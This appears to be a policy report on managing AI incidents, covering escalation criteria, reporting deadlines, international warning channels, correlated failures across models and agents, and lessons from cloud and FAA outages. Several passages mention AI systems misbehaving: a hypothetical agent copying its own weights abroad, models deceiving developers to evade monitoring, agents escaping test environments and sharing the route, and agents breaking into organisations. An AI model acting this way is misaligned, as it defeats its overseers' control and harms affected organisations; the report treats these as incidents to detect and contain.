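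For multi-system incidents, the fourth criterion matters most. The hospital, the haulier and the payroll bureau would each report a minor fault with dates, and only someone who grouped the reports would see that the problem was serious. EU rules already require banks to group related computer failures. They also use thresholds a bank can measure, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or an outage longer than 24 hours.

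Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, of which five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, but less well for harm that builds up slowly. At its peak, the Grok chatbot's image tool was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. The case came out as escalate once assessors had grouped the images. Yet Gomez and colleagues also report that the group reached only the third level of severity in any single category of harm, which is below the threshold, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. They scored the incidents themselves and acknowledge that others might score them differently.

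For harm that is always present at some level, they recommend watching for an abnormal change in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. The same method would suit the bank's faulty fraud filter, where a useful trigger would be a sudden rise in declined cards above the usual number.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict. In Class 0, they can contain the problem with measures no larger than closing one data centre. In Class 1, they have to close cloud regions or cut parts of the network. In Class 2, they have to shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, on a huge scale, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves this class for cases where the alternative is humanity permanently losing control.

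The right response also depends on the cause. If AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that cut the links between the systems and reset quickly, like trading halts. If an AI system is working against the responders, people should authorise each measure, with more senior officials approving the more drastic ones, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers are generally a poor choice in this second case because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

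Gruetzemacher wants the AI system to be disconnected if its circuit-breaker breaks down. That is sensible for a training run, but if hospitals depend on the model, the breakdown alone would cause an outage. The paper also doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident. Officials can use its classes to help decide how strongly to respond, but they still need another way to decide when to declare an emergency.

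### One incident, two rankings

Suppose a developer's agents are testing software for a payments company. At 8:00, one agent copies its own model's weights to a rented server abroad. The developer notices at 8:40, and the server's owner deletes the copy before anyone has used it. Meanwhile, a wrong setting has connected the test to the real card network, and other agents, following their instructions, are sending it practice payments. By 10:00 the network is so slow that shops across the country cannot take cards. The developer can still stop these agents, but the only quick way is to shut down a cloud region that also serves two airlines.

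Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the copied weights call for immediate escalation, although nobody was harmed. The card failure, taken alone, would rate an alert at most, because the developer still controls the agents behind it and all the shops are in one country. Gruetzemacher's classes rank the two events in the opposite order. The copied weights are Class 0, since one person deleted them from one server, while the card failure is Class 1. Both are at the mild end because Gruetzemacher wrote the classes with catastrophes in mind. The US cyber scale gives the same order as Gruetzemacher's classes, with perhaps yellow for the weights and orange or red for the card failure.

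The criteria of Gomez and colleagues and Gruetzemacher's classes give different results because the criteria identify who else needs to know about an incident, while the classes measure how much responders must switch off. A stolen model could be used in any country, so people in other countries may need to know about it even if responders have little to switch off. An emergency plan needs both measures because a single severity number would hide one of them.

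The two papers also disagree about intent. Gruetzemacher chooses between an automatic and an authorised response according to whether the AI is working against the responders. In the example, the copied weights look deliberate and the stray payments look accidental, yet both came from the same test. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out because responders can rarely establish it at the start, which makes theirs the more practical rule for the first hour. Responders could cut the agents off from the card network straight away, whatever the cause, and reconnect them only after ruling out an adversary.

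### Reporting deadlines

Once a company has declared an emergency, or should have, the law may require it to tell the government. Deadlines for reporting AI incidents vary widely.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
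| California's November proposal | Not yet law | As above, for a wider range of incidents | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or has good reason to believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Duties start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | The provider learns of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |

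CalMatters reports the proposed cut from 15 days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan also reports the 24-hour limit. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the original EU dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A separate EU code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models may sign, already sets a two-day deadline for a first report on such a disruption.

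The federal bill H.R. 9917 would require companies to report covered incidents, but its exclusion for structured testing might have exempted OpenAI from reporting the July attack.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. If it started only when a company formally found that an incident had occurred, the company could delay reporting by delaying that finding. New York's law addresses this by also starting the 72 hours when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes it. The 24-hour warning, which goes to a body such as the police, does not replace the later report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later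 ones, which are small amounts for a company with $500 million in revenue.

A shorter deadline does not help with incidents that the law does not cover. SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) counts stolen model weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The bank's fraud filter could close every petrol station in a city without meeting any of these conditions. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners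 want a lower threshold, so that the law covers incidents like the summer's hackings.

The EU rule has a different gap. It covers disruption of the services that a multi-system incident threatens, but only if the disruption is irreversible. Most outages are temporary, and a power cut that ended after a day might not qualify.

None of these deadlines is meant for the emergency itself. Hugging Face cut off its intruders about 58 hours after they first reached its internal data. Even if OpenAI had known about the break-in from the start, a report 72 hours later would have arrived after it was over, and one 48 hours later would have left about ten hours to act. By comparison, a nuclear plant has at most half an hour to warn its neighbours.

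Lawmakers could require a short warning first and a fuller report later. California requires only four things in a first report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An engineer could write that in ten minutes, and the law allows the company to amend it later. EU banks already send a first notice of a computer failure within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than a day after learning of it, then follow with fuller reports. An AI developer could reasonably meet the same four-hour limit.

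### How long warnings took in 2026

Published figures for delays in 2026 measure different things, and some have better support than others.

| Incident | Delay | What the figure measures | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | From the first access to internal data until OpenAI's warning | Both companies |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | Up to about 3 months | From the break-in until Anthropic found it | Anthropic |
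| An Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | From the tip until somebody detected it | Anthropic, as quoted in TechRadar |
| An OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare portal | 84 days | From the breach until OpenAI told Australia | The Mitiga executive in TechRadar |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | About 4 months | From the breach until Google confirmed it | The Mitiga executive in TechRadar |

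The first two figures are the most reliable because they come from the companies' own investigations. The third is at least specific, since the model sent the tip on 18 July and 72 days later was 28 September. The last two come only from an executive whose company sells help with such incidents, so they need confirmation from OpenAI, Google or the organisations affected.

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a government agency, Services Australia, runs the portal. The 84 days in the Medicare case is more than five times California's current limit and 28 times New York's, but those limits run from the day the developer finds out, while the executive counts from the breach. A shorter deadline would help only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before reporting it. If it found the breach in the first week, it kept a foreign government waiting for most of three months.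 If it found the breach on day 83, it reported quickly but should have searched its records sooner.

California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, even with a perfect deadline. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not mention victims or foreign governments. New York's financial regulator can choose to share reports with other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The federal practices of October ask developers to notify affected organisations, but following them is voluntary.

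A victim that is warned late also loses evidence. If it deletes its logs after 90 days, a warning on day 84 leaves it six days to save them. Lawmakers should therefore require the developer to warn any victim it can identify before writing to a regulator, just as the nuclear rules put local officials first. The developer could simply ask the victim, in one sentence, to keep its logs.

### Warning another country

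The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Sweden discovered the accident two days later, when radiation alarms went off at one of its nuclear plants, and Moscow made an announcement that evening. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government concerned must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Every member names a contact point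 available day and night. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, and it lets each government choose whether to report nuclear weapons accidents.

The United States and China have announced a much smaller arrangement for AI. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, which also reported the announcement. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

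Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident for the channel, who answers the call, how soon one side must warn the other, or whether incidents caused by a company's AI agents count if the government wasn't involved. Without such terms, the channel looks more like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up for emergency messages after the Cuban missile crisis than like the nuclear convention. A hotline can still be valuable. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Chatham House favours private channels of this kind because talks among many countries move too slowly for an emergency.

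But the channel connects only two governments. It would not have helped Australia, a close American ally, in the Medicare case, which involved an American company. A convention open to every country would cover such cases, and Australia would need it more than Sweden needed the nuclear convention. Swedish instruments could detect Soviet radiation without Soviet help, but a foreign agent that logs in with a valid password may leave nothing unusual to detect.

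A government also can't warn other countries about an incident it doesn't know about. The Soviet state ran the reactor at Chernobyl, but private companies run the leading American AI models. If a developer has 15 days to report an incident to California, a treaty that requires the federal government to warn other countries "forthwith" may produce no warning until the fifteenth day, and then only if California forwards the report. Faster domestic reporting therefore has to come before such a treaty, or at least at the same time.

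Governments could copy the convention's contact points without waiting for a treaty. Australia could publish a single phone number that is staffed at all hours, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep a list of such numbers for every country where people use their models. An engineer who found an agent in the Medicare portal on a Sunday would then know whom to call.

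## Estimating the chance that systems fail together

To decide how much to spend on backups, planners need to know how often a system and its backup will fail at the same time. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. If a hospital's AI supplier is down 1 per cent of the time, and so is its backup supplier, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are down at any given moment, which adds up to less than an hour a year.

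Multiplying two suppliers' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail together only if they fail independently. If both rent computers from the same cloud region, a fault in that region stops both at once, however reliable each supplier is. Multiplying ignores this shared risk, so it makes backups look more reliable than they are.

### The beta-factor model

Reactors rely on duplicate pumps and generators, so nuclear engineers had to face this problem early. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on it to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each system's failures has a common cause and stops both systems, while the remaining failures are independent. If each system fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is about

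βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Here βQ is the chance of a shared failure, and ((1 − β)Q)² is the chance that the two systems fail separately at the same time. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 for independent systems. The hospital should expect to be without both suppliers for about nine and a half hours a year.

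Shared failures account for more than nine-tenths of that time, so a third supplier with the same β would save the hospital only about 40 minutes a year. Halving β to 0.05 would save more than four hours. The hospital would therefore gain more from making its two suppliers less alike than from adding a similar third one.

The model also changes what the hospital should infer from a failure. If one supplier is down, the chance that the other is down too is about 11 per cent, not 1 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies similar reasoning when it judges how serious a pump failure was. It gives a plant no credit for showing afterwards that the spare pump worked, because the same cause might have affected both pumps. A hospital should likewise treat a bad update that did not affect its backup as a warning that both systems could fail together.

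### Where β comes from

Engineers estimate β from failure records. If each of two pumps has failed 50 times, and five of those failures hit both, β is 0.1. US nuclear plants report their failures to an industry body, and a national laboratory searches the reports for common causes. It found 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021. The NRC's reactor models use these events in a more detailed method, which estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. But the agency still considers the beta-factor model useful where data are scarce.

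Even these records have weaknesses. Analysts sometimes have to pool data from different kinds of equipment to get enough cases. The data will also understate the danger of a design flaw that would disable every pump but has rarely occurred.

AI has no comparable records. Nobody records failures from all developers in a common form, and a developer may replace a model within months, while a pump design can stay in service for decades. AI failures are also harder to define. A pump has failed if it doesn't deliver enough water, but a model can keep answering fluently after it has begun to swap days and months in dates.

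### Several reactors at one site

Before 2011, analysts generally estimated the risk from one reactor at a time, as if its neighbours were running normally. Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors, and the 2011 tsunami left only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators able to supply power. That generator was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked, and staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool. Two other air-cooled generators stayed dry, but the water flooded the switchgear that should have carried their power.

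The reactors also damaged one another. An explosion at reactor 3 wrecked hoses that workers had laid to cool reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 probably flowed through shared ducts into reactor 4's building, which exploded even though that reactor had no fuel in it.

Regulators responded by asking for estimates of the whole site's risk. The NRC ordered such a study in September 2011, Canada began to require plants to consider the effects of several reactors in 2014, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published a method in 2019. Analysts start with events that can affect every reactor, such as an earthquake or the loss of the grid. They follow all the reactors through the accident together, allowing for the fact that a shared generator or repair crew can be in only one place at a time. They then estimate the chance of damage to one reactor, two reactors and so on.

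The figures are still rough. In a preliminary review, the NRC found that only about 10 per cent of its 341 events involved similar components in different reactors. Until better estimates are available, its analysts multiply the usual shared-failure values by 0.1 when the equipment belongs to different reactors. They generally don't model failures shared by different systems within a reactor, and the agency acknowledges that this omission understates the risk. In one such failure, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998, an electric pump and a steam-driven pump both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the pump shaft.

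For AI, the equivalent of a site might be a cloud region or a popular model, and analysts would have to study all the hospitals that rely on it together.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators avoid much of this arithmetic with a rule called N-1, where N is the number of components in the system. They run the grid so that it can lose any one line, transformer or generator without overloading the rest. Computers repeatedly simulate each possible loss. After a real loss, operators must adjust the grid, typically within half an hour, so that it could survive another. FirstEnergy's staff could not do this in 2003 because they didn't know which lines they had lost.

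The rule applies however unlikely a particular loss is, so planners can use it without knowing β. But it covers the loss of only one component. Planners also study some double losses, such as two circuits on the same towers, and may accept power cuts in those cases. In August 2019, a lightning strike in England led to the loss of a wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators at almost the same time. The operator had enough reserve for the largest single loss it expected, about 1,000 megawatts, but the grid lost more than 1,800, and over a million customers lost power.

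A financial supervisor could apply the same N-1 rule to AI by asking each bank whether its essential services would continue if any one model were unavailable for a day. This is a good first test because the bank can answer without failure records. But the result depends on what the bank counts as one component. A bank that can switch between two models would pass if it counts each model separately, but if both run in the same cloud region, losing that region would stop both. N-1 is also designed for components that stop working, so it can miss a model that keeps running after a faulty date update.

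### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared wrong answers more easily than shared outages, because they can put the same questions to many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the answers of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

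Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can agree on them more often than random picking would predict, even if they fail independently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and still found more agreement than chance would explain. They also measured how differently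 the models wrote by checking how well a compression program could shorten one model's text using another's. The excess agreement was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. A buyer could use such a test to choose a backup model, though even the most different pairs shared some errors.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. To estimate β, one also needs to know how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

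effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Kohli chose many items on which people also disagree, so some of the "errors" were answers that differed from those of a narrow human majority.

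Newer models also tend to fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Models from different leading companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. Errors overlapped much less between leading models and small, openly available ones, with a correlation of 0.07. A small model may therefore be a more independent check on a leading model than a second leading model is, although it will make more mistakes.

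When there are more than two models, comparing them in pairs can also mislead about how often they all fail together. Suppose a hospital has three suppliers that are each down for four days in a hundred, and each pair is down together on two of those days. These figures are the same whether all three are down on the same two days or each pair overlaps on different days, in which case the hospital always has at least one working supplier.

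Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. The rate estimated from how pairs of models erred was about 2 per cent. Because 17 cases is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

The form of the question mattered even more. In Chen's test, there was no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, perhaps because with so many models, one will usually guess right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. A hospital's AI mostly writes its own answers, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often the models from all the hospital's suppliers would be wrong at once.

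Two tests in professional fields point the same way:

- *Law.* In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered questions on the Colombian legal system. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.
- *Medicine.* All seven systems in *ClinEdge* (2026) failed the same 11 of 32 real patient cases. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. The benchmark concentrates on unusual cases, so it does not give the failure rate in ordinary clinics.

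Some of these errors come from a shared habit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which four models all gave the energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. As with the confusion of days and months, a system can give consistent answers that don't match what its user means. Other shared errors may occur because the questions are hard. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Later theory explained how programs with no common code can still fail on the same difficult inputs.

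Ghanem and Al-Bander convert Kohli's result into a β of about 0.46. They report that the expected range under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, is 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of different designs. The table shows how much the choice of β matters if each system fails 1 per cent of the time.

| β | Source of the figure | Chance that both fail | Hours a year without either |
|---|---|---|---|
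| 0 | Independent systems | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | IEC 61508, for diverse electronics | 0.00015 to 0.0006 | 1.3 to 5.2 |
| 0.1 | The worked example | 0.00108 | 9.5 |
| 0.46 | Ghanem and Al-Bander, from Kohli's panel | 0.0046 | 41 |

The hospital should not plan for 41 hours of outage on this evidence, because Kohli measured wrong judgements about sentences, not downtime, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison only indicative. Two suppliers with separate servers could have a low β for outages but a high β for misreading a doctor's letter. The second supplier would then protect the hospital well against an outage but be a poor check on the first supplier's misreadings. The hospital therefore needs a separate estimate of β for each kind of failure.

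### How faults spread among agents

The models in these tests answered separately, but when agents work together, one agent's mistake can spread to others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a human colleague might question a strange result, whereas an AI agent typically accepts it and builds on it.

In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), researchers introduced 15,882 faults into the communication between agents. The faults had effects further along in 89 per cent of cases, and the agents failed their task in 80 per cent. About a fifth of the failures with complete records went unflagged. The experiment did not measure how often faults arise in ordinary use.

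A fault can also pass through several steps before anyone could notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs to their origins and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In one of the systems studied, 90 per cent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it. Responders who investigate only the agent that visibly failed will therefore often miss the original error.

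But errors don't always grow as they spread. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) passed text along chains of three agents and scored its unsupported or false claims. The score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, although the text lost a little accuracy and quality in other ways. The task may explain the difference. An agent that revises another agent's text can remove a false claim, while one that receives an instruction to pay an invoice may just pay it. Designers could therefore assign some agents to check claims before others act on them.

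It may be possible to predict which arrangements are most fragile. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how each agent responded to flawed input and combined the results along the workflow. Across six workflows, their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. All the agents used models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. A correct ranking does not give the probability of failure, but it would help a bank decide which of its workflows to test first.

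### What the estimates leave out

An analyst can include a shared cause in an estimate only after somebody has thought of it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes one that comparing models would not reveal. Different models can fail together because they all read the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted database. If a hospital's patient records contained the wrong dates, using two AI suppliers would not protect it. Perrow thought designers would always overlook some unplanned interactions of this kind.

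Agents that communicate are a harder case because their failures aren't independent. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Without communication, one or two agents would probably get out. If the agents share a message board, all 1,200 can get out using what one of them finds. The beta-factor model doesn't account for this, since β describes a fixed share of failures with a common cause and doesn't change as agents pass on what they learn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages in this way. For such groups, planners should estimate what the most successful agent could find and assume that the others will soon know it too.

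### Mapping dependencies

Planners can reduce the number of unknown causes by recording what each system depends on. Thapa and colleagues recommend dependency maps and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of an AI system's supply chain. They warn that maps of physical connections are not enough, because AI failures can also spread through shared models and data.

The hospital could start with its appointment system and list, for each supplier, the underlying model, cloud region, login service, source of patient records and firm that maintains the connection. Anything that appears under both suppliers is a possible common cause of failure. NRC analysts group reactor components similarly, by design, environment and maintenance, and note that components from different manufacturers can share a design. Two AI products with different names may likewise run on the same model.

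Suppliers may refuse to reveal some of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a sensible rule for auditors, that "unknown is not independent." If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the auditor should not give it full credit for being different. They also want the record to show what the system loads while running, which can differ from the product description. Companies change models and software often, so a map that the hospital updates once a year will soon be wrong. A detailed map of a whole sector would also be valuable to an attacker, so whoever holds it would have to guard it closely.

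A dependency map won't show whether two unrelated models misread the same letters. The hospital can test for this by giving both suppliers 1,000 old appointment letters and comparing the errors. If each model misreads 20 letters and the errors are independent, both would misread the same letter less than once on average. If they share eight errors, β for this task is about 0.4 (8 of 20), and the hospital should have a clerk check unusual dates instead of asking the second model.

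## What outages of shared digital services have shown

AI developers keep no common record of their failures, but companies that run other shared services often publish a detailed account after a bad outage. CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare have each done so since 2024. Planners can use these accounts to check their assumptions about updates, rollback and backups.

### Three outages before 2026

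Every day, CrowdStrike sends computers that run its security software new settings for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024, one file of settings relied on 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the file through, and the company did not release such files in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many could not download a correction, so staff had to restart them by hand. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Press CrowdStrike on July Failure, AI Dangers During House Hearing* reports that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800. Delta alone counted more than 5,000 cancellations, so the figure of 3,000 probably covers only the first day.

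Amazon's outage began late on 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, in its Northern Virginia cloud region. Two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. One copy ran slowly and replaced a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no addresses. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual machines had lost track of its servers, and its backlog took much longer to clear.

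Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites and filters out unwanted bots with a machine-learning model. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions duplicated entries in a file that the model uses. The file grew past a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles web traffic. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate servers, happened to fail at the same time.

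| Outage | Fault corrected after | Service recovered after | Who was hit | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 10 days, for about 99 per cent of machines | Airlines, hospitals, emergency call centres | Little effect, since the file crashed only Windows machines and large models mostly run on Linux |
| Amazon, October 2025 | About 2 hours 40 minutes | About 14 hours, longer for some databases | Snapchat, Venmo, Lloyds Bank and many others | The AI search service Perplexity failed |
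| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Just under 6 hours | X and thousands of other websites | ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users |

In all three cases, engineers corrected the original fault long before the service recovered. An AI developer is therefore too optimistic if it plans to end an incident by restoring the last good version but hasn't practised restarting everything that depends on it.

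The Cloudflare outage also showed that two AI suppliers can fail together. ChatGPT and Claude come from competing companies that train their own models, but a hospital clerk who kept one website as a backup for the other could not have reached either.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both mistakenly treated a faulty file as routine data and sent it everywhere quickly, with less caution than they used for new software. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model's standing instructions or a list of blocked requests. A short text file can change how a model behaves in a thousand companies, so developers should release it in stages, as they would new software.

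### Microsoft's 24 hours

Most users of Microsoft's email service lost access to their mailboxes on 12 November 2026. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the disruption to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic to its online services. The defect made the servers freeze under heavy load.

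Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* that the defect came from a fix the company began installing in July. The defect did no harm for more than three months. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the same gateway while nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's servers were out of service. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems sent the frozen servers' traffic to the remaining servers, which froze in turn, and barriers that should have contained the failure did not work. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

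The outage was therefore a common-cause failure, because every server had the same defect, and also a cascade.

Microsoft introduced the July change gradually over several weeks, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), but its load tests mostly used older machines, on which the defect is milder. Staged updates would have limited the damage in CrowdStrike's case, but they cannot catch a fault that appears only months later under an unusual load. AI developers should therefore also test how a new model version behaves when a backup has failed and traffic is at its peak.

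Microsoft's recovery from its global outage was slow because each repaired server received so many waiting requests that it froze again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes five steps for every server, including two restarts. The first servers returned to the older code 15 hours after the outage began. An AI developer could have the same problem if thousands of agents kept repeating their failed requests, so it should restore customers' access in groups.

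Teams and several other services recovered before email because they could move to a second gateway of a different design and email could not. This is good evidence for having a fallback, although Teams had earlier made the problem worse by moving onto the email gateway.

International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper records. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also failed, and the outage disrupted Anthropic and OpenAI, which use Microsoft's services. One consultancy estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

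### The ground stop

On Friday 13 November, while Microsoft was still clearing its email backlog, data flooded the network that carries radar and radio signals to US air traffic controllers. The FAA halted departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m., according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). The instability affected 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres.

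The nationwide ground stop was the longest since September 2001. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, including 9,082 by major airlines, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA does not attribute all of these cancellations to the ground stop. Reuters counted more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and more than 1.5 million affected passengers, in The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

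The failure began at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper telephone line with optical fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the account FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. A technician had tried to install a new router on 21 October and given up. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fibre line had a fault, and eventually "forced it through". The router then flooded the network over the backup copper line. A backup that stays connected to the live system can evidently spread a failure.

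The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it badly, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco, which makes the older routers, largely agreed with Duffy in a report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco added that L3Harris prolonged the problem by noticing it late. Each company would benefit if another were blamed, and Bedford's findings were preliminary. But the companies agree that newly installed equipment flooded the older routers with messages.

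### Separate outages or hurried patches

Other failures followed within days. Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo complained of problems, and United Airlines and Apple had disruptions. On Tuesday 17 November, the NSA's classified internal network failed intermittently, and the agency told staff to stagger their arrival at headquarters.

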